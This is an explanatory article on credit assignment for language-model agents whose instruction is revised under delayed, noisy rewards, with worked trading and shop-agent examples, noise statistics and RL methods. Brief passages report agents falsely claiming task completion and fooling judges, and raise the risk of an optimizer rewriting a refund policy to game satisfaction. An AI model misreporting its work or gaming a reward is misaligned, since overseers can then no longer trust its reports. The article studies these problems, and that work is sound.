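# Credit assignment under delayed, noisy reward for language-model agents steered by a text instruction

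## The agent, its instruction and the late reward

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision contributed to a later outcome. It arises whenever a learner makes many choices and receives a single reward for all of them. A chess player who resigns on move sixty may have made the decisive mistake on move twelve, but the result alone doesn't show this.

The learner is an agent built on a large language model, a program that produces text and whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, set by training. The agent acts in an environment over several steps and receives the result of each step before taking the next. Developers can improve it by training the weights further, or by leaving them unchanged and rewriting the instruction, the text that tells the model how to act. A second language model, the optimizer model, can do this rewriting using records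 of the agent's performance. It then faces an unusual form of the credit-assignment problem, because it has to correct a page of prose using a profit figure or a yes-or-no result that arrives well after the decisions behind it.

The problem is older than language models. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked about a program that has won a game of chess or checkers: "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" He thought that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works only when the parts that earn the credit are nearly independent, and that machines with such parts solve only easy problems. The question carried over to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner tries actions and receives numerical rewards. Sutton (1984), in his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement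 Learning*, named the part that concerns time "temporal credit assignment", and the name is still used.

### Two agents

A trading agent decides once a day what to hold, and its owner judges it on profit. The agent in *ATLAS* (Papadakis, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) reads daily summaries of market data and news and places orders in a stock-market simulator. The agent in *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks up prices and news itself, runs calculations in Python, and then divides a simulated portfolio among 15 large American companies and cash. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which a language model traded its user's real cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026.

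Profit is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues point out that a loss may come from careless research or from a shock that no research would have caught, and that a gain may be luck.

The second agent answers customers of an online shop, and it learns only at the end whether it has resolved the request. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind in which a language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. To succeed, the agent must therefore process the return of the bottle and mention both $54.04 and $41.64 in the conversation.

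After the conversation a program computes

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the shop's database ended up exactly as it should and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contained the required information. One wrong entry or one missing figure makes the whole product zero. Since the check looks at the end state, many different conversations can earn the full mark, as *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes about this style of grading. A full mark can also hide a fault: an agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm has broken the shop's policy and still gets its 1. Real shops often have less to go on than this. According to *TabAgent* (2026), a verdict on whether a deployed agent completed its task is often missing or late.

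### Steps, rewards and policies

A step is one action by the agent and the environment's response. For the shop agent, a step is a message and the customer's reply, or a database lookup and its result. For the trader, it is one day's allocation and the market movement that follows. An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to outcome, and a trajectory is the record of an episode's observations, actions and results.

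A reward is a number that the environment gives. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step to the last step $T$:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

For the shop agent, every reward before the last is zero, so the return $G_t$ is the same at every step. The harmless lookup of Mei's order therefore gets the same return as the decision that ruined the conversation.

The trading agent gets a profit figure every day, but this makes its case only partly easier. A share bought on Monday may gain nothing until the following week, and Thursday's profit comes largely from positions the agent opened earlier. Trading also has no natural last step, so someone has to decide where to cut the record before scoring it.

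A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each possible action. A language model with an instruction is exactly such a rule. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $P$ for the instruction and $h$ for everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode. Then the probability of action $a$ is

$$\pi_P(a \mid h) = p_\theta(a \mid P, h).$$

Changing $P$ while holding $\theta$ fixed produces a different policy, so Kim and colleagues call the instruction a "text-parameterized policy". The text can constrain behavior tightly. Before its instruction was revised, their agent computed the same five statistics, as instructed, on at least 90% of days in a flat month, in a sharp fall with a recovery, and in a steady rise. It never calculated value at risk, a standard estimate of how bad a loss could get, even during the fall, although the model could do so and did after the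 instruction changed.

### The improvement loop

Someone writes a first instruction, $P$. The agent works under $P$ for a while, perhaps a week of trading or a few dozen conversations. When the outcomes arrive, a program turns them into a score. The optimizer model reads the score and the trajectories, or a summary of them, and writes a revised instruction, $P'$. The agent then works under $P'$, and the cycle repeats.

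Papadakis and colleagues write one turn of this loop as

$$P_{k+1} = U(M, H, s_k, \text{summary}).$$

Here $k$ counts revisions and $s_k$ is the score of $P_k$ over five trading days. $H$ is the list of earlier instructions with their scores, and $M$ is a standing brief to the optimizer model. The update rule $U$ is a call to that model. Under the brief, the model must diagnose the likely failings of the current instruction, write a new one, list the changes and state their expected effects. The model may edit only the block that holds the agent's priorities and constraints. The slots for each day's data and the required format for the agent's orders stay fixed, and the system rejects any draft that breaks them.

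The shop agent's prompt also needs a part that the optimizer model cannot change. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, the agent's prompt combines generic guidelines with the policies of the particular business. The optimizer can reasonably rewrite the guidelines. If it could also rewrite the refund policy, it might raise customer satisfaction by allowing refunds the shop does not want to give.

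Methods differ considerably in how much information they give the optimizer model. Kim and colleagues, who also revise the instruction every five trading days, provide a daily record of the allocation, the agent's written reason for each holding, and how each stock and the whole portfolio then performed. They consider profit alone too ambiguous, so they include the reasons for the optimizer model to check it against. They tell the model to connect specific observations in the records to specific lines of the current instruction.

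Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, study loops of this type across games, machine-learning pipelines and question answering. They name two of the choices. The credit horizon is the number of steps of each trajectory that the optimizer model sees, and the batch is the set of separate episodes or examples that it sees for one revision. In their experiments, the best setting of each varied by task. They also cite a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated optimization, and they suspect this is because such choices are hard to make. Their results do show that a poor choice can make the loop fail, but their explanation of engineers' motives is a conjecture.

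### Which step, and which sentence

When an outcome is poor, the optimizer model must identify which step caused it and which part of the instruction caused that step.

Suppose Mei mentions the pet bed and the chair, and the agent exchanges them immediately, at step 5. That uses up the one return or exchange allowed on the order, so the bottle cannot go back, and nothing the agent does in the next ten steps can earn the reward. The answer to the first question is therefore step 5, even though the conversation may have continued politely for some time and the complaint came at the end.

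The second question is harder because a failed episode looks much the same in three different situations. The guidelines may contain a faulty sentence that can be deleted, such as "deal with each request as soon as the customer makes it". They may contain nothing on the subject, in which case the fault is a missing sentence, which can't be found by searching the existing text. Or they may cover the case well but the model did not follow them this once, so an edit would fix little.

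In an example from Kim and colleagues, the trading agent's decisive step was clearly its allocation on January 24, 2025. The agent with the original instruction held 10.7% of its portfolio in the chipmaker Nvidia, while the agent with the revised instruction held 2.9%. Nvidia fell 17.0% on the next trading day, and the two portfolios lost 1.11% and 0.03% respectively. But the revised instruction differed in several ways relevant to that allocation. It gave priority to longer-term evidence, used news and short-term figures only for confirmation, and added checks before the agent took a large position in a volatile stock. One day's results are not enough to tell which of these rules mattered, or whether the agent was just lucky, since the same caution would have looked like a defect if Nvidia had risen 17%.

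Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, divides credit assignment into a temporal part, which concerns actions spread over time, and a structural part, which concerns the internal components that produced an action. When a written instruction steers the agent, these components are the instruction's sentences. Agogino, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, instead uses "structural" for dividing credit among several agents with a common task.

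Minsky had already discussed a failure of structural credit assignment that closely resembles a problem in prompt editing. A program by Friedberg was designed to write small programs of 64 instructions each. After every run, it credited or blamed individual instructions according to whether the whole program had worked. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky's explanation was that only functional groups of instructions can earn credit, since a single instruction does nothing by itself. Sentences in a prompt are more self-contained than machine code, but they also depend on one another. For example, a rule to "confirm first" means little without another that specifies what needs confirming.

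### How a text edit differs from a weight update

A weight update rests on a gradient, a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the expected return would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training estimates this list, $\hat g$, from experience and moves every weight a small distance along it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \hat g.$$

The step size $\alpha$ is deliberately small, so a bad estimate barely changes behavior and many later updates can correct the error.

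A month's profit cannot be differentiated with respect to a word in the instruction, and there is no halfway point between a sentence and its replacement. Researchers nevertheless use the term "textual gradient" for written criticism that describes how a text should change. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) presents such criticism as an emulation of the numerical procedure, with a model's comments on how to improve the prompt replacing the derivative. But a numerical gradient has an entry for every weight, whereas a textual one does not specify where in the prompt the change belongs, as *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) observes. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the analogy experimentally and found that the methods often improved performance, but that the analogy did not accurately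 explain how they behaved.

The instruction is also revised only a few times. Papadakis and colleagues ran their trader for two months and scored it every five trading days, which allows about eight revisions. In the one-month trials of Kim and colleagues, only three revisions could take effect before the end. Errors can cancel out over the thousands of updates in gradient training, but with only three or eight revisions, each one has to be mostly right.

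Each revision applies at every step, because the model reads the whole instruction each time. A sentence that the optimizer model adds because of Mei's pet bed will also apply to the next customer, who wants to change an address, and to all the conversations that were going well. Kim and colleagues' unrevised agent ran code about once a day, and under revised instructions the average rose to between 2.6 and 4.5 times a day, depending on the market. The method is attractive for the same reason, since one good sentence can fix a recurring mistake by the next morning without a training run. But a sentence based on a wrong diagnosis takes effect just as fast, and the trader then follows it for five days before anyone scores the result.

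## How much a late, noisy outcome can reveal

The shop agent may succeed once and fail once when given Mei Davis's request twice under the same instruction. A score therefore depends on both luck and the quality of the instruction. If the optimizer model attributes every change in score to its last edit, luck will sometimes lead it to rewrite good sentences or keep bad ones. How often this happens depends on the size of the noise relative to the effect of an edit.

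### Where the noise comes from

Randomness enters a score through the environment, the model's own sampling, the choice of tasks, and the grader. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) write in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that few benchmarks measure any of these.

For the trader, the environment is the market, where a sensible allocation can lose money. For the shop agent, it includes the simulated customer, who may word the same request differently each time. The computer running the task can also affect the outcome. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six allowances of memory and processing power. The model scored 6 percentage points higher under the most generous allowance than under the tightest. The engineers also noticed that pass rates shifted with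 the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but they did not measure this. A fixed allowance does little harm to a comparison because it applies to both instructions, but running $P$ in a busy week and $P'$ in a quiet one can skew the result. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since recalibrated time, memory and processing power for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts.

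The model also adds randomness. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the model should always take the most likely token. In practice, rounding errors that vary with how the server groups requests can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two temperature-0 runs on the same software repair that were identical for the first 93 tokens. One agent then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The other wrote "Let me check the Django source code", searched the whole directory and succeeded.

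The choice of tasks matters because a week of simple address changes will flatter any instruction. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from run-to-run randomness with the law of total variance. If $A$ is the outcome of an episode and $x$ the task, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(E[A \mid x]\big) + E_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[A \mid x]\big).$$

The first term is the spread in difficulty between tasks, and the second is the scatter between repeated attempts at one task. Suppose half of the shop's requests succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time. The average is 50% and the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the tasks and 0.09 from the attempts. With $n$ tasks and $m$ attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

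$$\frac{0.16}{n} + \frac{0.09}{nm}.$$

Trying 40 different requests once each gives a standard error (the typical size of the error in the average) of 7.9 points. Trying ten requests four times each also takes 40 attempts but gives 13.5 points, because repetition shrinks only the second term, the variation between attempts at the same request. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore advise using a fixed budget to add requests before adding attempts per request. If an evaluation compares two instructions, scoring both on the same requests also removes much of the first term, the variation between requests.

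The grader is the easiest source of noise to overlook. A program that compares databases usually gives the same verdict each time it grades the same output. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran the graders of 108 professional tasks five times on the same outputs, and every verdict stayed the same. But the graders were sometimes consistently wrong. For each model, between 2 and 9 recorded passes became failures when the team graded the saved work again. Other graders give results that vary between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores agents by how much faster they make 32 scientific programs run, and timing the same finished programs again changes an agent's score by about 1.5 points.

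### How far identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of how much scores vary between runs. They ran three models at two temperatures in two agent programs, repeating each configuration ten times on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 episodes. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points and was largest for a model at temperature 0. A published gain of two or three points from one run of each system could therefore be luck.

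These models were fairly weak by late-2026 standards, but stronger ones have the same problem. In tests by Liu and colleagues, scores from independent runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Tencent's Hy4-Preview. Both figures are rough because each comes from only three runs. They are larger than the weaker models' figures partly because luck averages out less over 32 tasks than over 500.

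Variation between runs of the same agent can hide which of two agents is better. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was larger than the full range of the six averages. When they compared two agents on the same model using the average of three runs for each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the possible draws.

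An agent's result on a single task varies far more between runs than its average score does. Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs, five times with each of five models. Depending on the model, 18 to 46% of the tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, with newer models that included Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, 27 to 42% of tasks switched between pass and fail. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reset its business software to an identical state before every run, yet one model's score on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall scores from five runs of one coding agent had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

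This matters for the improvement loop because the optimizer model usually reads individual trajectories. An average over 500 tasks may vary by only a point or two between runs, but the five failed conversations the optimizer model reads may include two that would have succeeded on another try. It will probably attribute those two failures to a sentence in the instruction, even though no sentence caused them in any useful sense.

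Selecting runs by their outcome makes the problem worse. Sediqin and colleagues found that recorded passes tended to be better than repeats of the same tasks, and recorded failures worse. This is regression to the mean. If someone collects failures, edits the instruction and retries the same tasks, some will succeed even if the edit did nothing.

Some agents are more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports a computer-operating agent whose partial-credit scores were the same in all five runs on 48 of 50 tasks. Its average of about 91% left less room for variation, but its scores were also stable on the six tasks it never fully completed. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested single tool calls, which have no later steps where early differences could grow, at temperature 0. Over ten repeats, the result changed in at most 2.7% of their 150 cases.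 When they reworded the user's message without changing its meaning, average accuracy moved by no more than about two points, but different cases passed. Editing an instruction may well also change which cases pass, so a newly solved task is weak evidence that the new wording is better.

### What delay adds

Even a perfectly measured return would say little about one step, because it also contains the effects of all the others. Write the return as a sum of contributions, one from each of $T$ steps:

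$$G = X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_T.$$

If the contributions are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of $G$ is $T\sigma^2$, and any one step accounts for a share of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{T}.$$

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 steps. A step's average share of the credit therefore ranges from 10% to less than 1%.

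The longer the trader waits to judge a decision, the more examples are needed to detect its effect. Suppose a good decision on Monday adds 0.5% to the portfolio by the next day, and the market moves the portfolio by a random 2% a day. After one day, the effect is a quarter of the noise. Independent daily noise grows with the square root of time, so after five days the noise is 4.5% and the same 0.5% effect is about a ninth of it. After twenty days the noise is 8.9% and the effect is about an eighteenth of it. The number of examples needed to detect an effect is proportional to the inverse square of this ratio, so judging the decision after twenty days takes twenty times as many examples as judging it after one.

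Equal, independent contributions are an idealization. In Mei's failed conversation, the hasty exchange at step 5 has a real share close to 1, but the final reward of zero does not distinguish it from the other fourteen steps. Bjarnason and colleagues also expect longer episodes to vary more, since a small early difference has more steps in which to grow, but they did not measure variance against length.

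An instruction is easier to judge than a step, because it acts throughout. If it adds an amount $\delta$ at every step, its total effect is $T\delta$ while the noise is only $\sqrt{T}\,\sigma$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{T\delta}{\sqrt{T}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{T}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}.$$

A longer record therefore helps to show whether the whole instruction works, while making it harder to see which decision did the work.

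### How many episodes a comparison needs

Suppose each of two instructions gets $n$ independent outcomes, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true difference between their averages is $\delta$. The observed difference has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% significance level, which raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no difference, requires the observed difference to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To pass that bar 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting $\delta$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

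$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use the same rule with the constant rounded to 16. For the gaps they observed between agents on one model, the rule requires 39 to 113 runs per agent.

For the shop agent, take an edit that raises the success rate from 40% to 50%. A success-or-failure outcome with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 before the edit and 0.25 after it. These two variances replace $2\sigma^2$:

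$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.24 + 0.25)}{0.10^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 384.2,$$

which rounds up to 385 episodes per instruction, or 770 in all.

For the trader, take an edit that adds 0.1% a day against daily noise of 2%, and test the two instructions on independent days:

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times 2^2}{0.1^2} = 15.68 \times 400 \approx 6{,}270.$$

That is about 25 years of trading days for each instruction. An edge of 0.1% a day is very large, since it compounds to nearly 29% a year.

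Both results are sensitive to the size of the effect, which enters as a square:

| Effect of the edit | Outcomes needed per instruction |
|---|---|
| Success rises from 40% to 45% | 1,529 episodes |
| Success rises from 40% to 50% | 385 episodes |
| Success rises from 40% to 60% | 95 episodes |
| Success rises from 40% to 80% | about 20 episodes |
| Gain of 0.1% a day, noise 2% | about 6,270 days |
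| Gain of 0.5% a day, noise 2% | 251 days |
| Gain of 1% a day, noise 2% | 63 days |

So a sentence that ruins most conversations shows up within a few dozen of them, and a modest improvement doesn't.

The formula assumes independent outcomes, constant conditions, roughly normally distributed averages, and an effect size and number of outcomes chosen in advance. Improvement loops break most of these assumptions. Repeated attempts at one task are not independent samples of what customers want, and markets change. Testing ten candidate instructions and keeping the best also raises the false-alarm rate far above 5%.

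This standard may be stricter than a loop needs, because a loop makes progress if it picks the better instruction more often than the worse one. With 40 conversations under each of the shop agent's instructions, a test would detect the rise from 40% to 50% only about 15% of the time, but keeping the instruction with the higher score would be right about four times in five. Keeping the higher scorer helps the trader much less, because after five days under each instruction, the one that is truly better by 0.1% a day has only about a 53% chance of scoring higher.

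### What a score carries, and what a written comment adds

Information theory measures the same difficulty per episode. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An outcome with success rate $p$ carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At a 40% success rate this is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. At 5% it falls to 0.29 and at 1% to 0.08, since an agent that nearly always fails rarely produces a surprise. With a success rate of 2%, a batch of 40 episodes has a 45% chance of containing no success at all, and the optimizer model then has nothing to compare the failures with.

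Even that one bit mostly reflects luck. If an episode is equally likely to have used the instruction with 40% success or the one with 50%, its outcome carries only about 0.007 bits about which one was used. Under the assumptions above, the trader's daily profit carries about 0.0005 bits on the corresponding question, even though it runs to several decimal places. By comparison, picking out one step among 50 takes 5.6 bits, and picking out one sentence among 20 takes another 4.3.

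A written comment can supply that many bits at once. For example, "The agent exchanged the bed and chair at step 5 before asking whether the customer wanted anything else" identifies the step and the fault, and implies the missing rule. *POLCA* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for improving prompts and programs under noise, cites several systems in which suitable written feedback made optimization much faster than scores or preferences alone did.

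But a comment can be specific and wrong. Ren and colleagues warn that feedback from people or language-model judges may be noisy and subjective. Sediqin and colleagues cite work by Advani and colleagues on whether judges notice when an agent falsely reports success. Confident wording swayed the judges, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In their own study of 97 tasks, Sediqin and colleagues confirmed between 17 and 55 false claims of completion per model. A reviewer that trusts the agent's closing message may look for the fault in the wrong place or miss it.

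Averaging reduces the effect of luck on the scores, because good and bad luck eventually cancel. It doesn't remove an error that a judge makes every time, so a hundred comments from a judge swayed by confident prose will mostly share the same mistake. Zhang shows that a text record can lack the information needed to tell even whether a step helped or hurt, so a more careful reader wouldn't always help either.

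## How reinforcement learning spreads a late reward, and what carries over to text

Reinforcement learning researchers usually turn a single late reward into a separate number for each step. Some of these calculations need only a record of what happened, so they are just as useful to someone rewriting an instruction, but the rest require weights that can be adjusted.

### The standard tools on four steps

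In a short version of Mei Davis's conversation that ends well, the agent looks up her order at step 1. At step 2 it asks whether she wants anything besides the exchange. At step 3 it quotes only one of the two amounts she asked about. At step 4 it returns the bottle, gives both amounts, and receives a reward of 1.

The simplest credit for a step is its return. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that come later:

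$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 1$, all four steps get a return of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they get 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Discounting assumes that the steps nearest the reward mattered most. In a long episode, this can leave the early steps with very little credit. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the first of 50 steps gets only 8% of the final reward. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) describes this problem in agents that must chain several searches before they can answer a question.

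A return also ignores how well things were going anyway. The value $V_t$ is the return the agent can expect just before step $t$, given everything so far. When the reward is 0 or 1 and there is no discounting, this is simply the chance of success. Subtracting it gives an estimate of the advantage:

$$A_t = G_t - V_t.$$

Here $V_t$ is the baseline, the result already expected. Suppose that, in many similar conversations, the chance of success is 0.5 before step 1 and still 0.5 after the lookup. It rises to 0.8 once the agent knows about the bottle, then falls to 0.7 because Mei still lacks one of the amounts. The advantages are therefore 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

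In weight training, the advantage determines how far, and in which direction, to push the probability of each action:

$$\nabla J = E\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

$J$ is the expected return, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change in the weights that makes the action more likely. Subtracting a baseline makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average, because probabilities sum to 1 and so a constant bonus for every action cancels out. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, subtracting 0.9 from each outcome cuts the average squared multiplier on $\nabla \log \pi$ from 0.9 to 0.09.

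The lookup at step 1 still has an advantage of 0.5, although it changed nothing. It gets credit for everything that went right afterward. The temporal-difference error avoids this by comparing neighboring values:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the four errors are 0, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3. The question at step 2 earns credit for raising the chance of success, and the half-answer at step 3 gets a small penalty even though the conversation succeeded. The errors add up to 0.5, the difference between the final reward and the initial expectation. Sutton illustrated the idea in 1988 with weather forecasting. Someone predicting Saturday's weather can correct Thursday's forecast on Friday, using Friday's better forecast, without waiting for Saturday.

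The method depends on accurate value estimates. Suppose the agent had instead exchanged the bed and chair immediately at step 2, and so failed. If the estimated chance of success fell from 0.5 to 0 after step 2, that step would receive the entire penalty of −0.5. If the estimate stayed at 0.5 until the end despite the mistake, the whole penalty would go to the polite goodbye at step 4. With the same faulty estimate, the plain advantage would blame all four steps equally, which is vague but less misleading.

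Generalized advantage estimation mixes the two approaches with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$A_t^{\lambda} = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the temporal-difference error, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is $G_t - V_t$. A low $\lambda$ relies on the value estimates and inherits their systematic errors, or bias. A high $\lambda$ relies on the actual outcome and picks up the luck of every later step, which is variance. For the successful conversation, with $\gamma = 1$:

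| Step | Value before it | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the order | 0.5 | 0 | 0.163 | 0.5 |
| 2. Asks what else Mei wants | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.5 |
| 3. Quotes one amount of two | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 4. Returns the bottle, gives both amounts | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Eligibility traces produce the same totals while the episode is still running. The program keeps a number, called a trace, for each past step. The trace starts at 1 and is multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ at every new step. When a new error arrives, each past step receives the error multiplied by its trace. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the trace of the lookup in step 1 has shrunk to 0.125 by step 4, so the lookup receives about 0.04 from the final error of 0.3.

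### How outcome training treats an episode

The values usually come from a critic, a second network that learns to predict returns. A critic for a language model can be as large as the model itself, so many developers do without one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, gets its baseline from repetition instead. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward compared with the group's:

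$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

If the shop agent attempts Mei's request eight times and succeeds twice, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

Every step of an episode then gets that episode's number, so the half-answer at step 3 gets +1.73, like every other step. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the baseline reflects the agent's prospects at the start of the task and isn't updated as they change. If all eight attempts in a group fail, the group provides no training signal. At a success rate of 2%, this happens in 85% of groups.

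Uniform credit works at all because, over thousands of episodes, a harmful step appears more often in failures than in successes, and the undeserved credit and blame mostly cancel out. Zhang calls it a crude approximation that holds up for shorter episodes. It is also slow for agents. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) points out that each attempt in a group may be a long software session, and training has to wait for the whole group to finish. Its alternative uses one attempt per task but brings back the learned value model.

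### Three ways to tell the steps apart

Zhang counted 56 methods for assigning credit in language-model training published between January 2024 and July 2026. Three from 2026 score each step without training a critic.

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses hindsight. After a successful episode, a program adds the outcome to the model's prompt and computes how probable the model now finds each action it took. The score of an action is its average probability per word or part of a word, and dividing by the average score in the episode gives a ratio:

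$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\text{mean}_k\, \pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)}.$$

The program limits the ratio to a fixed range and multiplies the step's return by the limited ratio. If the four steps above scored 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the ratios would be 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 1, so the question at step 2 would get three times the credit of the half-answer. HCAPO standardizes this signal and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. In successful episodes, it ignores negative corrections to avoid penalizing steps that may have helped.

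With a model of 7 billion weights, HCAPO had a success rate of 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and 73.8% on WebShop, where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. Tan and colleagues compared these results with GRPO figures of 77.6% and 66.1%, which they copied from an earlier paper. In *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reran GRPO on the same model and got 82.0% and 72.9%. Against those figures, HCAPO's gain on WebShop would be less than a point. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO, an older method that compares actions taken from the same observation, was about a point or less. The hindsight calculation took about 8% of HCAPO's training time.

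In the theory behind the ratio, the denominator is the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome. HCAPO uses the episode's average instead, so a routine action that was always likely, such as the order lookup, can score well even if it contributed nothing.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, work with search agents whose questions have a known short answer. A frozen copy of the original model reads the record up to each tool call, and a program computes how probable that model finds the correct answer. Let $d_k$ be the remaining gap after $k$ tool calls, meaning the average negative log-probability of the correct answer plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

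$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

This is a temporal-difference error with $V = \log(d_0/d_k)$. A search that halves the gap gets a credit of $\log 2$, about 0.69, whatever the gap's size, and a useless search gets about zero. The credits add up to a total that depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't raise its total by adding unnecessary searches.

One-step credit can undervalue a search that only lists links, because the probability of the answer jumps later, when the agent opens one of them. Tao and colleagues therefore give each call a weighted average of the progress made by that call and the next two. They add this average to the GRPO signal at a fifth of the weight.

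On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches in a fixed collection of documents, the 4-billion-weight model scored 7.2 before training, 30.0 after GRPO and 35.6 with TRACE. A 30-billion-weight model went from 8.4 to 36.4 with GRPO and 42.6 with TRACE. With the longest look-ahead tested, however, the smaller model scored 28.9, below GRPO without step credit. These comparisons used single training runs, so small gaps between settings mean little, but spreading credit over too many steps seems to have cancelled the benefit.

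Han and colleagues' method, CCPO, compares each step with similar moments in other attempts at the same task. It looks for steps where the agent saw exactly the same thing, then gives more weight to those with a similar history. This matters because an identical observation can mean different things. In one ALFWorld task, an empty toilet-paper hanger shows progress if the agent has just taken the roll, and a wasted trip if it is still searching for one. To measure similarity, CCPO combines a frozen model's internal representation of recent steps with simple facts such as the number of steps so far and whether the agent has been here before. The weight of a comparison step falls exponentially with its distance $D$ from the step in question:

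$$w \propto e^{-D/\tau}.$$

Each step then gets two credits. Historical credit is the step's return minus the weighted average return of its comparison steps. Future credit is the change in estimated value over the next two steps. The estimate at each end is the weighted average of the final rewards, discounted for distance, that comparable attempts later earned. A detour in a successful episode can therefore have good historical credit but poor future credit.

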